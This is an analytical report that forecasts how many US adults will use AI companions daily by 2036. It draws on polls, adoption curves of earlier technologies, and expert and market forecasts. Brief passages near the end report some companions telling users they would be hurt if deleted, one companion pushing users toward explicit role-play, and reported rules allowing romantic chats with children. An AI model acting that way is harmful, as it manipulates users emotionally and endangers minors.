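The age difference could be generational, in which case people now in their twenties will keep the habit as they age, or it could reflect a stage of life, in which case they will lose interest once they have partners, children and less free time. Pew's figures for companionship are nearly equal at 18 to 29 and 30 to 49, which counts slightly against the stage-of-life explanation, but use for emotional support falls from 20% to 13% between those groups. Older people may also just be slower to start. To distinguish these explanations, a pollster would have to repeat the same question for years and follow people born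 at the same time. AP-NORC does not appear to have published a second set of results, and Pew has only one so far.

Whether people keep the same rate of use as they age makes only a small difference to adoption by 2036. If everyone kept their current age group's rate as they grew older, and new adults matched today's under-30s, Pew's 4% would rise to about 5% in ten years, assuming the mix of ages stayed the same. If new adults used companions at twice that rate, the total would be about 6%. A much larger increase would require today's adults to change their habits.

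### Preferring AI to friends and family

Few companion users prefer talking to AI over friends and family. In Elon's survey, 59% generally preferred friends and family, 27% valued both similarly and 11% preferred AI. That 11% is about 3% of online adults. The result is hard to interpret because Elon's broad definition of companion users included people who used AI only for amusement, and they had little reason to prefer it to their friends.

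Other answers suggest that AI has a more personal role in some users' lives. Thirty-nine percent had told AI things they would not tell other people, and 20% said it was at times more reliable than friends or family. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% would not miss it at all. Only 6% said their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking with other people.

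Pew also asked all chatbot users how chatbots affected their relationships with other people. Most (72%) said chatbots neither helped nor hurt, 13% said they helped and 15% said they hurt. These answers are weak evidence about whether chatbots displace human contact, because people may not notice a gradual change in how often they call a friend.

### A range for daily use today

AP-NORC found that 6% of US adults use AI for companionship every day. This is the only direct measure of daily use here, and it is the baseline for the expert forecasting panel. Excluding the 2% who answered "almost constantly", which is a doubtful figure, leaves 4%.

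Pew's figures suggest that daily use is lower, since only 4% of adults in its survey ever use a chatbot for companionship. In AP-NORC's poll, 16% were users and 6% were daily users. If the same ratio held in Pew's survey, 1.5% of adults would use a chatbot daily for companionship and nearly 4% for emotional support or advice.

In Elon's poll, 36% of companion users used chatbots daily for any purpose, and 29% of those daily users had turned to AI when lonely at least once in six months. This last group makes up about 3% of adults online. They didn't necessarily turn to AI when lonely every day, so 3% is an upper limit for daily use of this kind. That limit may be somewhat too low, because Elon's figures imply that about 15% of adults online use chatbots daily, while Pew found that 24% of all adults do. With Pew's share, the limit would be nearly 5%.

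A defensible estimate is therefore that 1% to 6% of US adults, or roughly 3 million to 16 million people, use AI for companionship daily, with about 3% as a best guess. The lower half of the range fits a strict definition of "companionship", and the upper half includes people who mainly want emotional support. The range does not apply to other countries, because all the adult polls behind it are American.

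A forecast should still start from 6% if a poll with AP-NORC's wording will settle it. If that wording and careless answers inflated the 2025 figure, they will probably inflate the next one too.

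## How earlier social technologies spread

Polls give a rough starting level for daily use of AI for companionship but no trend yet, so forecasters look to the history of other technologies. Many of these spread along an S-curve: a few people adopted them first, large numbers followed within several years, and growth slowed as the share of users neared a ceiling. Whether AI companions will follow the same curve, and at what level their use would plateau, depends a good deal on which earlier technology they resemble.

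### Two models of the S-curve

The simplest formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

share(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here share(t) is the share of the population that uses the technology at time t, in years. K is the adoption ceiling, the share at which the curve levels off. The growth rate, r, sets how steep the curve is, and t0 is the date when the share reaches half of K. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

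The curve is based on the assumption that each year the share rises by roughly r × share × (1 − share/K), so new users arrive in proportion to both the number of existing users and the room left below the ceiling. This means people adopt only because others already have. The curve is also symmetrical, so growth slows after t0 as gradually as it sped up before.

The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 to predict sales of household goods, also allows for people who adopt on their own:

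growth per year = (p + q × share/K) × (K − share)

K − share is the percentage of adults who will eventually adopt but have not yet. Each year, a fraction p of these people adopt without copying anyone, perhaps because of an advertisement, while q measures how strongly people copy existing users. If the ceiling K is 50% of adults, p is 0.02 and q is 0.4, about 1% of adults (0.02 × 50) adopt in the first year. Once 20% of adults use the product, growth reaches (0.02 + 0.4 × 20/50) × 30, or 5.4 percentage points a year. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic, with r equal to q.

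Both models assume that the ceiling on adoption is fixed and that nobody stops using the technology. These assumptions are reasonable for first purchases of a refrigerator, or for the share of adults who have ever tried an AI companion, but poor for daily companionship use, which people can stop at any time.

### Adoption figures since 1920

The US Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003) gives yearly figures for household technologies. For social networks, *Social Media Usage* (Perrin, 2015) combined 27 Pew Research Center surveys, and Pew later extended the series to 2019. The smartphone figures also come from Pew, with the 2015 figure taken from a Digital Trends report, *Smartphone usage soars in US as other devices’ popularity declines*. *Disintermediating your friends* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2019) used national surveys from 2009 and 2017 that asked Americans how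 they had met their partners.

| Technology | Population | Early | Middle | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | US households | 35% in 1920 | 62% in 1950 | 90.5% in 1970 |
| Radio | US households | 39% in 1930 | 73% in 1940 | 91% in 1950 |
| Television | US households | 9% in 1950 | 64.5% in 1955 | 87% in 1960 |
| Cable television | US households with a television | 20% in 1980 | 56% in 1990 | 68% in 2001 |
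| Social networks | US adults | 7% in 2005 | 46% in 2010 | 72% in 2019 |
| Smartphones | US adults | 35% in 2011 | 68% in 2015 | 91% in 2025 |
| Meeting a partner online | Heterosexual US couples, by the year they met | 0% before 1995 | 22% in 2009 | 39% in 2017 |

Adoption curves differ far more in their ceilings than in their shapes. Television levelled off at about 98% of households, and has since slipped from nearly 99% to about 97%, according to TVB's *National Television Penetration Trends* (2022). Cable stopped growing at 68%. Social media use stayed near 70% of adults for the five years to 2021 (Pew Research Center, 2021), but 81% of adults in the same survey said they used YouTube. Some of them evidently did not think of YouTube as social media, so the plateau depends partly on how respondents understood the term.

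National curves also hide large differences between age groups. By 2010, 78% of adults under 30 used social networks, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over. Much of the later growth came from older people. By 2015, use had reached 35% in the oldest group and had risen only to 90% in the youngest. A survey of students in 2010 would have suggested that adoption was close to its limit, even though more than half of all adults had yet to join.

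### Technologies that need other users

Economists call products such as telephones and social networks network goods, because they become more useful as more people have them. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one. Television isn't a network good, and neither is an AI companion, which works equally well however many people use it.

Social networks fit the logistic model better than television did. In that model, the fraction of remaining non-users who adopt each year rises in proportion to the share who already have the technology. Assuming a ceiling of 70% of adults, about 6% of those still to join social networks did so between 2005 and 2006, and 29% between 2008 and 2009. That is nearly a fivefold increase, while the share of existing users rose between three and four times. For television, assuming a ceiling of 98% of households, 16% of the remaining households bought a set in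 1950 and 26% in 1956, although ownership had grown eightfold in between. The number of commercial stations also rose from 98 to 441, which may explain some of even that modest increase. People seem to have bought televisions largely because they wanted one, regardless of how many others already had one.

If companions spread like television, they could grow quickly without first building up a critical mass of users. They might also lose users more easily than Facebook does, because people who stop talking to a chatbot don't lose touch with other people by quitting, though losing the chatbot may still hurt.

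The Great Depression provides a rough test of whether network goods keep their users in a downturn. The share of households with a telephone fell from 41.6% in 1929 to 31.3% in 1933 and did not pass its earlier peak until 1942. On farms the decline was longer, from 38.7% in 1920 to 25% in 1940, according to *Telephone-Farms Reporting, by Divisions and States*, a US table of farm equipment. Radio ownership, by contrast, nearly doubled in the 1930s. Each cancelled telephone made the remaining ones slightly less useful, but money probably mattered more, since a telephone brought a regular bill and a radio cost little once bought. The telephone shows that adoption can fall, stay below its peak for more than a decade and then recover, which neither the logistic nor the Bass model allows.

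### Online dating, stigma and a false plateau

Online dating resembles AI companionship more closely in that people once found it embarrassing. Smith (2016) gives Pew's figures from three surveys in *15% of American adults have used online dating sites*.

| Share of US internet users | 2005 | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that people who use online dating sites are desperate | 29% | 21% | 19% |
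| Agree that online dating is a good way to meet people | 44% | 59% | 62% |
| Have ever used an online dating site | 11% | 11% | 14% |

Stigma probably slowed the adoption of online dating, but these figures do not show that its decline alone was enough to speed adoption up. Attitudes improved most between 2005 and 2013, when the share of people who had used a dating site did not change. Use then rose quickly with the arrival of phone apps, although attitudes had barely changed. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, the share who had used a dating site or app went from 10% in 2013 to 27% in 2015. Stigma may have had to fade before the apps could succeed. Rosenfeld told Stanford News (2019) that the stigma seemed to have worn off by 2017.

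Stigma may also affect AI companions differently from online dating. People who date online eventually have to meet someone, and their friends may ask how the couple met, but a person can talk to a chatbot for years without telling anybody. Embarrassment might therefore reduce the use people admit to pollsters more than it reduces actual use.

Surveys of couples show that a forecaster could reasonably mistake a temporary plateau in adoption for its limit. In the 2009 data, the share of heterosexual couples who had met online appeared to have levelled off at about 22% from 2005 onwards. By 2017 the share was 39%, and Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute at least half of the growth after 2010 to phone apps. Daily Citizen's *Most American Couples Meet Online, Survey Shows* reports a figure above 50% for couples who met in 2021, though the pandemic had restricted many other ways of meeting.

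About 65% of same-sex couples who met in 2009 had met online, and the share was almost the same for those who met in 2017. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that a large pool of possible partners is most useful to people who have trouble finding one elsewhere. Adoption of the same technology can therefore level off much higher among people with few alternatives than among everybody else. If AI companions follow that pattern, the national average would be a poor guide to how many isolated people use them.

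### Products that stayed small

The best-known technologies are a biased sample because analysts rarely keep long records of products that fail to catch on. Second Life, an online world run by Linden Lab where people socialise through characters they design, is a useful exception. In 2007, many commentators expected it to become a normal part of the internet.

BetaNews' *How Many Users Does Second Life Really Have?* (2007) reports the company's estimate that 3.2 million people had signed up for Second Life and about 10% of them had stayed. The number of people online at once peaked at 88,199 in early 2009, according to Engadget's *Second Life user-concurrency spends year in slow decline* (2009). That December, people were still creating more than 9,000 accounts a day, but Engadget found that activity was flat. Schultz's *Why Second Life STILL Has 600,000 Regular Users at 16 Years Old* (2019)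 quotes an estimate of 600,000 regular users out of 36 million accounts created by 2013. The total later reached 57 million accounts, and Schultz's *Second Life Infographic* cites an estimate that active users had stayed between 500,000 and 600,000 for more than ten years.

An S-curve fitted to Second Life's accounts would have shown healthy growth throughout that period, though only about 1% of the accounts belonged to active users. The share is 14% for MiniMax's companion apps, which are much younger. According to GamesBeat, Second Life's remaining users have been there for about 14 years on average and support an economy of roughly $650 million a year. Dedicated companion apps could similarly keep a small, very loyal audience while a steady stream of newcomers try them and leave.

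Voice assistants are a less clear case. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that about a third of US adults have a smart speaker, more than 11 years after Amazon introduced the Echo. Smartphones reached 68% of adults within about eight years of their introduction in 2007. But a single figure can't show whether speaker ownership has stopped growing. It also measures ownership rather than conversation, so a household that uses its speaker only to play music counts the same as one where somebody talks to it every evening.

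### General chatbots as the nearest current curve

General assistants are spreading about as fast as the most successful technologies in the table spread in their best years. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) puts use at 33% of US adults in 2024 and 49% in February 2026, a gain of roughly 11 points a year over about a year and a half. Television gained 14.5 points in its best year after 1950, and social networks gained 13 in their best year.

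Pew changed its question between the two surveys. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. In 2026 it asked whether people use them. Someone who had tried ChatGPT once and given up could answer yes to the older question and no to the newer one, so the true increase may be somewhat larger than 16 points.

A longer series exists for ChatGPT alone, in Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026).

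| Year | All US adults | 18 to 29 | 30 to 49 | 50 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| 2024 | 23% | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% |
| 2025 | 34% | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 2026 | 44% | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |

Growth among the youngest adults slowed to 3 points in the latest year, while every other age group gained between 9 and 14. The new wording may explain part of this, since young people are the most likely to have tried ChatGPT and stopped. If the slowdown is real, it matters for AI companions, because adults under 30 are also the most likely to use chatbots for company or emotional support. Most of them already use a chatbot, so further growth in companionship use among them would have to come mainly from existing users who start using it for that purpose.

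Many non-users do not expect to start using chatbots soon. In the February survey, 5% of them said they were highly likely to use one within a year, and another 16% said they were somewhat likely to. If all of them did so and no current user stopped, total use would reach about 60% in early 2027. Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots. They were judging today's chatbots, though, and people in 2005 might have said much the same about social networks.

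### Two ceilings from the same early figures

Suppose polls find that 3% of adults used AI for companionship every day in 2025 and 4.5% did in 2027. The 2025 value is close to the best guess from existing surveys, and the 2027 value is invented. A logistic curve has three unknowns, K, r and t0, so with only two polls a forecaster can choose almost any ceiling K and still draw a curve through both points.

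With a ceiling of 12%, the two polls give a growth rate of r = 0.29 and a midpoint in late 2028. The rate is the difference between ln(4.5/7.5) and ln(3/9), divided by the two years between the polls. Each fraction is the percentage of adults who use companions divided by the gap between that percentage and the ceiling. With a ceiling of 40%, the same calculation gives r = 0.22 and a midpoint in early 2036.

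| Year | Ceiling of 12% | Ceiling of 40% | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0 |
| 2027 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0 |
| 2029 | 6.2% | 6.6% | 0.4 |
| 2031 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 1.5 |
| 2033 | 9.3% | 13.1% | 3.7 |
| 2036 | 10.7% | 19.5% | 8.7 |
| 2045 | 11.9% | 35.0% | 23.1 |

For six years the curves stay so close together that a single poll of 1,400 people could not reliably distinguish them. By 2036 one is nearly twice as high as the other. A larger poll in 2031 would help, but only if the earlier readings were accurate, and survey results fluctuate. For example, Pew Research Center's *Mobile phone ownership* recorded cellphone ownership of 80% in January 2010, 85% in September and 81% in December. Those swings were surely too large and too quick to reflect only real changes in ownership.

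Several years of accurate predictions do not confirm a forecast's assumed ceiling. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 90%, fitted to Perrin's figures for social networks in 2005 (7%) and 2006 (11%), predicts 25% for 2008 and 46% for 2010. Both predictions match what Pew found, so the forecast would have seemed reliable in 2010. But the curve also predicts 83% for 2015, when the actual figure was 65%.

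The Bass model does not solve this problem. It requires estimates of p and q as well as the ceiling, so it needs at least as much data. Forecasters have to get the ceiling from somewhere else, such as a judgement about which earlier technology is most like AI companions.

### Which comparison suits companions

One argument for expecting rapid growth is that people can find companionship in products they already use. A household in 1950 had to buy a television, and a single person in 2005 had to join a dating site, but anyone who already uses ChatGPT can start confiding in it immediately. The adoption of general chatbots is therefore the best guide to how many people will have access to a companion, and how soon.

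Many people don't use an AI assistant even when they have easy access to one. Meta has built its assistant into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and 71% of US adults use Facebook, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025). Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that no more than about a fifth of adults in any age group use Meta AI. Although some people may use it without recognising the name, the gap between access and reported use is wide.

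In Pew's 2026 survey, 49% of adults used chatbots and 4% used them for companionship, or about 8% of chatbot users. If chatbot use rose to 80% of adults and that 8% share held, only about 6.5% of adults would use chatbots for companionship. The figure might be even lower, because most of the new users would be older people, who are less inclined to use chatbots for company.

Online dating is the closest match among these technologies for estimating the ceiling on adoption. It serves an intimate need, and many people who could use it never do. It also carried a stigma and benefited from a change in the product. Pew Research Center (2023) found that 30% of US adults had ever used a dating site or app in 2022, the same as in 2019, but only 9% had done so in the past year. The match is imperfect because successful daters leave. Companion users have no equivalent reason to stop, so a larger share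 of those who try one might stay. But a dating app can lead to a human partner, and people who want one may see little point in a substitute.

Television is a better model of how a product can spread without a network, but its 98% ceiling is a weak guide to how many people will adopt AI companions. Television offered something that nearly every household wanted and few had at home, whereas most people already have friends and family to talk to. To approach television's ceiling, companions would have to attract people who are content with the company they have, and few of today's users prefer AI to friends and family.

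## What forecasters expect by 2030 and 2040

Forecasters can't tell from early figures where adoption will level off, so they have to rely partly on judgement. The most detailed judgements about AI companions come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying in June 2025. The panel's median expert expects the share of US adults who use AI for companionship every day to rise from 6% in 2025 to 15% in 2030 and 30% in 2040.

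### The panel's forecasts

Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions.

The companion question appeared in the panel's third wave, which the institute published in November 2025. Panelists forecast what proportion of adults would "self-report using AI for companionship at least once daily" by New Year's Day of 2027, 2030 and 2040. They could see AP-NORC's results, Anthropic's figure for affective conversations with Claude and Character.AI's count of 20 million monthly users.

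For each date, panelists gave a median forecast, the value they thought the result was equally likely to exceed or fall below. They also gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the result.

| End of | Median expert | Middle half of experts' medians | Typical expert's own range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 8% to 15% | 7% to 15% |
| 2030 | 15% | 10.9% to 25% | 10% to 25% |
| 2040 | 30% | 16% to 40% | 15% to 45% |

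The third column shows how much the experts disagree with one another, and the last shows how unsure a typical expert is. For 2040, a tenth of the experts gave medians above 60%. Superforecasters' predictions were similar to the experts'. The public's median for 2040 was only 20%. The typical member of the public gave a range of 15% to 25%, much narrower than the typical expert's. Members of the public disagreed with each other almost as much as the experts did, so many of them were probably too confident.

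Applied to today's adult population, the experts' median forecasts amount to 27 million daily users at the end of 2027, about 40 million in 2030 and 81 million in 2040.

### Reasons for high and low forecasts

Many panelists with high forecasts expected loneliness to create demand. One cited the US Surgeon General's 2023 declaration of a loneliness epidemic, which said about half of adults were affected. A panelist with a low forecast argued that about a quarter of adults go to therapy and that AI companionship would level off at the same share. Murphy and colleagues think the therapy figure may come from a survey in which about 23% of adults had received counselling or medication for their mental health in the past year. Neither number measures demand for a daily companion, because lonely people may want human company and people who would never pay for therapy may be happy to talk to a free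 chatbot.

Another panelist considered Facebook the best analogy, because about half of US adults used it daily in 2021. The same panelist asked Gemini for Facebook's peak usage and got 72% of adults in 2015. That figure can't be right, since Pew found that 65% of adults used any social network that year. Unlike AI companions, Facebook is a network good, meaning it becomes more useful as more people join.

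Panelists disagreed about how far better technology would increase the use of AI companions. Those with high forecasts expected companions to become more emotionally intelligent and to adapt to each user. They also expected phones, cars and glasses to bring companions to people who had never looked for one. One wrote that constant access "turns companionship into a series of micro-interactions throughout the day". But a pollster might not record such use. Another panelist had AI assistants in the car, the kitchen and a pair of glasses, and missed them when they were unavailable, but did not use them for companionship. Panelists with low forecasts doubted that AI could replace human connection at all. One thought most people would find its company unfulfilling and might see relying on it as "a kind of failure".

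Forecasters with high estimates also treated young people's use as an early sign of what most adults would later do, while those with low estimates expected older people to resist and the novelty to fade. Younger adults replacing older ones would raise Pew's 4% to only about 5% or 6% in ten years, so the generational argument alone can't justify a forecast of 30%.

Many forecasters who gave high estimates thought that governments were unlikely to regulate companions and that stigma would decline. California, New York and China now have rules for companion chatbots, so the assumption about regulation already looks doubtful, although regulation may not reduce use much. Forecasters who gave low estimates expected reports of suicides linked to companions to damage trust and lead to restrictions.

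The experts also forecast what would slow the adoption of AI in general. One possible barrier was a backlash against AI's social and environmental effects, including the mental health consequences if AI replaced much human companionship. The median expert expected no more than a quarter of panelists to say in 2030 that this backlash had been a significant barrier.

### Reading a 2036 forecast from the medians

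The panel gave no forecast for 2036, but its medians lie close to a logistic curve with a ceiling of 35% of adults and a growth rate of 0.22 a year:

share(t) = 35 / (1 + 4.83 × exp(−0.22t))

Here t is the number of years since mid-2025. The constant 4.83, which is (35 − 6)/6, makes the curve start at 6%. At the end of 2036, t is 11.5 and the curve gives about 25%.

No panelist gave this curve, and the medians do not establish its ceiling. A straight line rising 1.55 percentage points a year fits the medians slightly better.

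| End of | Median expert | Logistic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 2030 | 15% | 14.3% | 14.5% |
| 2036 | not asked | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| 2040 | 30% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| 2050 | not asked | 34.4% | 45.5% |

The 2036 figure is about 24% or 25% with either curve, because 2036 falls between two dates that the panel forecast. The two curves diverge soon after 2040. A quarter of the experts expect more than 40% of adults to use AI companions daily by 2040, which is above the logistic curve's ceiling.

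The same interpolation between the 2030 and 2040 ranges puts the middle half of experts' forecasts at roughly 14% to 34% for the end of 2036. A straight line from 6% to the public's 2040 median gives about 16%.

A rise of about 1.5 points a year is slow compared with the recent growth of general chatbots, at about 11 points a year. But the panel still expects a very high level of daily companionship use by 2040, at 30% of US adults. In early 2026, only 24% used a chatbot daily for any purpose. Even if 75% did so by 2040, two in five of them would have to use chatbots daily for company to reach 30%.

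### How the choice of poll could decide the result

A poll from 2027 will settle the first forecast. The choice of poll could affect the result more than any change in people's behaviour, because the rules allow polls about companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships.

The experts expect daily use to rise by 4 points between mid-2025 and the end of 2027. That is less than the existing gap between AP-NORC's 6% and the roughly 1.5% implied by Pew's narrower question. If actual use grows two and a half times by 2030, as the median expert expects, a poll using Pew's wording would find about 4%. If that were the latest poll, AI companionship would appear to have declined from AP-NORC's 6% in 2025.

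A loose definition could produce the opposite error. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, about 10% of online adults both count as companion users and use a chatbot every day, though not necessarily for company. If a pollster reported that group as daily companion users, the figure would match the panel's 2027 median without any growth in use.

If no suitable poll exists, the institute will run its own survey through an online platform such as Prolific and copy the wording of earlier polls as closely as possible. This survey could overstate use if people who take paid online surveys are unusually keen on AI.

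Summaries of the forecast have also made its meaning less clear. Murphy and colleagues say the 15% expected in 2030 covers every use that the settlement rules accept, but they compare it with AP-NORC's 6% for companionship alone, so part of the apparent growth could come from counting more uses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) restates the forecasts as shares of adults who will "use an AI companion daily", which readers could easily take to mean apps like Replika.

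A more basic doubt is whether AI experts are good at predicting social behaviour. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that AI forecasters have predicted technical progress much better than politics and culture. Nardo's main example is the essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions mostly held up while its political and cultural ones mostly did not. One essay is weak evidence about a panel of 339 people, but the doubt matters here because AI companionship depends on culture at least as much as on technical progress.

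### Later waves and expected effects on relationships

The panel's experts made their companion forecasts more than a year ago, before Pew published its 4% figure and before Character.AI went bankrupt. Later waves have covered other subjects, such as robotics and the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a wave on catastrophes and other dangers. The institute's summaries of the eighth and tenth waves don't include a new forecast of companion use.

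Panelists have come to expect somewhat more from AI in general. In the spring of 2026, they again rated its likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technological importance, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. The experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some panelists might now give higher forecasts for companions too, but these ratings don't show how many people want AI companions.

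In the same wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel predicted how AI would affect Americans' ability to form meaningful relationships with other people over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected that ability to worsen, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters.

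In the same survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States to be positive, and 72.7% thought it would make people better at solving problems. If the same experts also answered the question about relationships, at least a quarter of them must expect AI to be good for the country but bad for people's relationships.

These percentages count the people who hold a view without measuring how much harm they expect. An expert who foresees a slight decline in social skills counts the same as one who foresees widespread isolation. The question also covered all AI, so some panelists may have been thinking of automated dating profiles or addictive video feeds. And it asked about people's ability to form relationships, which is different from how much time they spend together. The answers therefore can't be converted into a displacement rate, and a later poll couldn't easily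 prove them right or wrong. Experts and superforecasters also differed by more than 17 points despite giving similar forecasts of companion use, which is another reason for caution.

In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), 38% of chatbot users thought it very or somewhat likely that AI models would form deep relationships with humans within a decade. Respondents could have meant that a few people would have such relationships or that most would.

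### Prediction markets

Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, gave a 68% chance in April 2026 that a dedicated AI companion app will reach 500 million monthly active users before 2035 (*Will there be an AI Companion app*). The estimate had been 67% in June 2025, and only one more trader had joined since then, for a total of 35. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects such estimates, still listed 68% in late June 2026 and warns that its forecasts have limited precision.

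That probability looks much too high. To reach 500 million, Character.AI would need about 42 times its present audience, and Talkie and Xingye together would need to grow about 25-fold. A general assistant is the product most likely to reach that size, but the rules require an app that explicitly caters to companionship. They also exclude companions that WhatsApp or Discord add to their existing services. Some traders may expect ChatGPT or a similar product to qualify by adding a companion mode. The market's last listed price also predates Character.AI's bankruptcy.

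In November 2025, 92 Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of October 2032 for when most Americans will personally know someone who has dated an AI, with a range from February 2029 to May 2038. This could happen even if very few people date AI. If each person knew about the love lives of 100 others, and people who had dated an AI were spread evenly through the population, 0.7% of adults would be enough for half the country to know one. In the Elon poll, about 2% of online adults had used AI for romantic chat within six months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether people who date AI tell their friends.

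### Revenue forecasts

Consultancies often forecast the size of a market in dollars, which is a poor guide to how many people use a product. Forecasters on Manifold are predicting whether yearly revenue from AI romantic partners will exceed $10 billion before 2030 (*Will the AI-powered romantic partners market exceed $10 billion yearly revenue*). The number of users needed to reach that figure depends almost entirely on the average revenue per user.

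| Revenue per monthly user | Example | Users needed for $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 a month | Talkie and Xingye in 2025 | 8.3 billion, roughly everyone on Earth |
| $0.44 a month | Character.AI in August 2026 | 1.9 billion |
| $10 a month | An invented subscription that every user pays | 83 million |

Revenue can also grow while the number of users falls, if a company shows more advertisements or charges its most devoted customers more. Those customers may account for much of the value. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert estimated that US chatbot users would need to be paid an average of about $450 to give up AI for a month. Panelists noted that a minority of heavy users dominated that average. If a subscriber uses ChatGPT for reports at work and conversation at night,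 no accounting rule determines how much of the subscription is for companionship.

The Manifold question allows that nobody may find enough evidence to settle it. One commenter thought the market for AI partners was impossible to predict directly and instead gave a valuation of about $8.19 billion for the dating-app market.

Data on how often people return to a service and how long they stay are more useful. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* found that visitors to romantic and sexual companion sites stayed for less time and returned less often than visitors to sites that combined romance with coaching and personal support. One explanation is that the romantic products were still poor, in which case use could rise as they improve. But some visitors may only want a short sexual chat, and better technology would not necessarily make them daily users.

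## What could speed up or hold back adoption

The panel's experts disagreed about how far better technology, new laws and changing attitudes would affect the use of AI companions. Each can change how many people become daily users, how many stop, or both. A forecast for 2036 needs to treat starting and stopping separately, because they affect the adoption ceiling and the speed of growth differently.

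### Starting, stopping and the ceiling

The logistic and Bass models assume that nobody quits. A simple model that allows for quitting has two rates. Each year a fraction a of non-users take up daily companionship use, and a fraction b of daily users give it up. Use levels off when as many people stop as start, which happens at:

ceiling = a / (a + b)

The gap between current use and the ceiling closes at an annual rate of a + b, the sum of the starting and stopping rates. The rates used below are invented.

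| Case | Non-users who start each year | Users who stop each year | Ceiling | Time to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1% | 20% | 4.8% of adults | 3.3 years |
| Twice as many start | 2% | 20% | 9.1% | 3.2 years |
| Half as many stop | 1% | 10% | 9.1% | 6.3 years |

Companies can nearly double the ceiling on AI companion use either by attracting twice as many people or by losing half as many. Use approaches the higher ceiling about twice as fast when companies attract more people as when they lose fewer. The model leaves out people who start because their friends did and treats everyone as equally likely to start, so it is better for comparing these effects than for predicting how many people will use AI companions.

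### Memory, voice and devices

Better memory should mainly reduce the number of people who stop using AI companions. A companion that remembers a sister's illness or a bad job interview is harder to replace than one that forgets each conversation, because a user who switches has to explain everything again.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) suggests another reason why people might stay. Human relationships often end when someone moves away or dies, but a relationship with an AI has no natural end. Some Replika users reported guilt about deleting or neglecting their companion, and some companions made this worse by saying they would be hurt. These accounts come mostly from online forums, so they don't show how common the feeling is. Designers could make it easier to leave by building in an ending, as with some Tamagotchi virtual pets, which grew up, found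 a partner and moved out.

Voice and wearable devices are more likely to increase the number of people who start using AI companions, since people can talk while they drive or cook. These devices may also help people who find typing difficult. Still, about a third of US adults already have a smart speaker, and few adults use any AI for company. Older speakers were poor at conversation, so they are only a rough guide to what better ones might do.

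Talking toys will have little effect on adult use by 2036. The toy company Curio sells stuffed animals that use a language model to talk with children as young as 3, but a child who was 3 in 2025 will be only 14 in 2036. Robots for older people could make more of a difference, because just 1% of Americans aged 65 and over told Pew that they used a chatbot for companionship. But someone has to buy the robot, while a chatbot can run on a phone the older person already owns.

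### Companion features in general assistants

The product decisions that affect adoption most will probably be those of the companies that run general assistants. If a new feature led 1% of ChatGPT's billion monthly users to use the chatbot for companionship, ChatGPT would gain 10 million companion users, nearly as many people as use Character.AI each month.

Some large companies had already moved in this direction by 2025. Elon Musk's xAI put companion characters into its Grok app, including one that pushed users towards sexually explicit role-play. Knox and colleagues note that the version of the app for Apple devices was reportedly rated for ages 12 and up at the time. They also cite a report that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" exchanges with children.

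Adult content would probably attract more people who try a companion than people who use one daily, since visitors to romantic and sexual companion sites tend to return less often. An assistant that remembers its users and asks how their week went might therefore raise the maximum level of daily use more than one that only permits erotic chat. It could also make companionship harder to measure, since many of its users would still think of it as a work tool.

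### When longer chats make money

Character.AI's accounts give reason to doubt that companion apps are lucrative. Its revenue and operating losses imply monthly costs of about $14 million. If 45% of this went on running the AI models, computing cost roughly $6 million a month, more than the company's monthly revenue of $5.3 million and well over twice its advertising income. Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025), however, describes companion apps as lucrative because they can hold people's attention.

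At those prices, a user who doesn't pay probably costs the company more with every extra hour of chat. If computing costs fell by three-quarters, to about $1.5 million, advertising would more than cover them, and longer sessions could become profitable. Companies could then afford to offer free companions with fewer limits, which would raise the ceiling on adoption by attracting people who would never pay.

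A company that sells subscriptions gains most when users renew, because a user who pays $10 a month brings in the same amount after ten minutes of chat as after ten hours. It may still encourage long sessions if it believes that heavy users are the most likely to stay.

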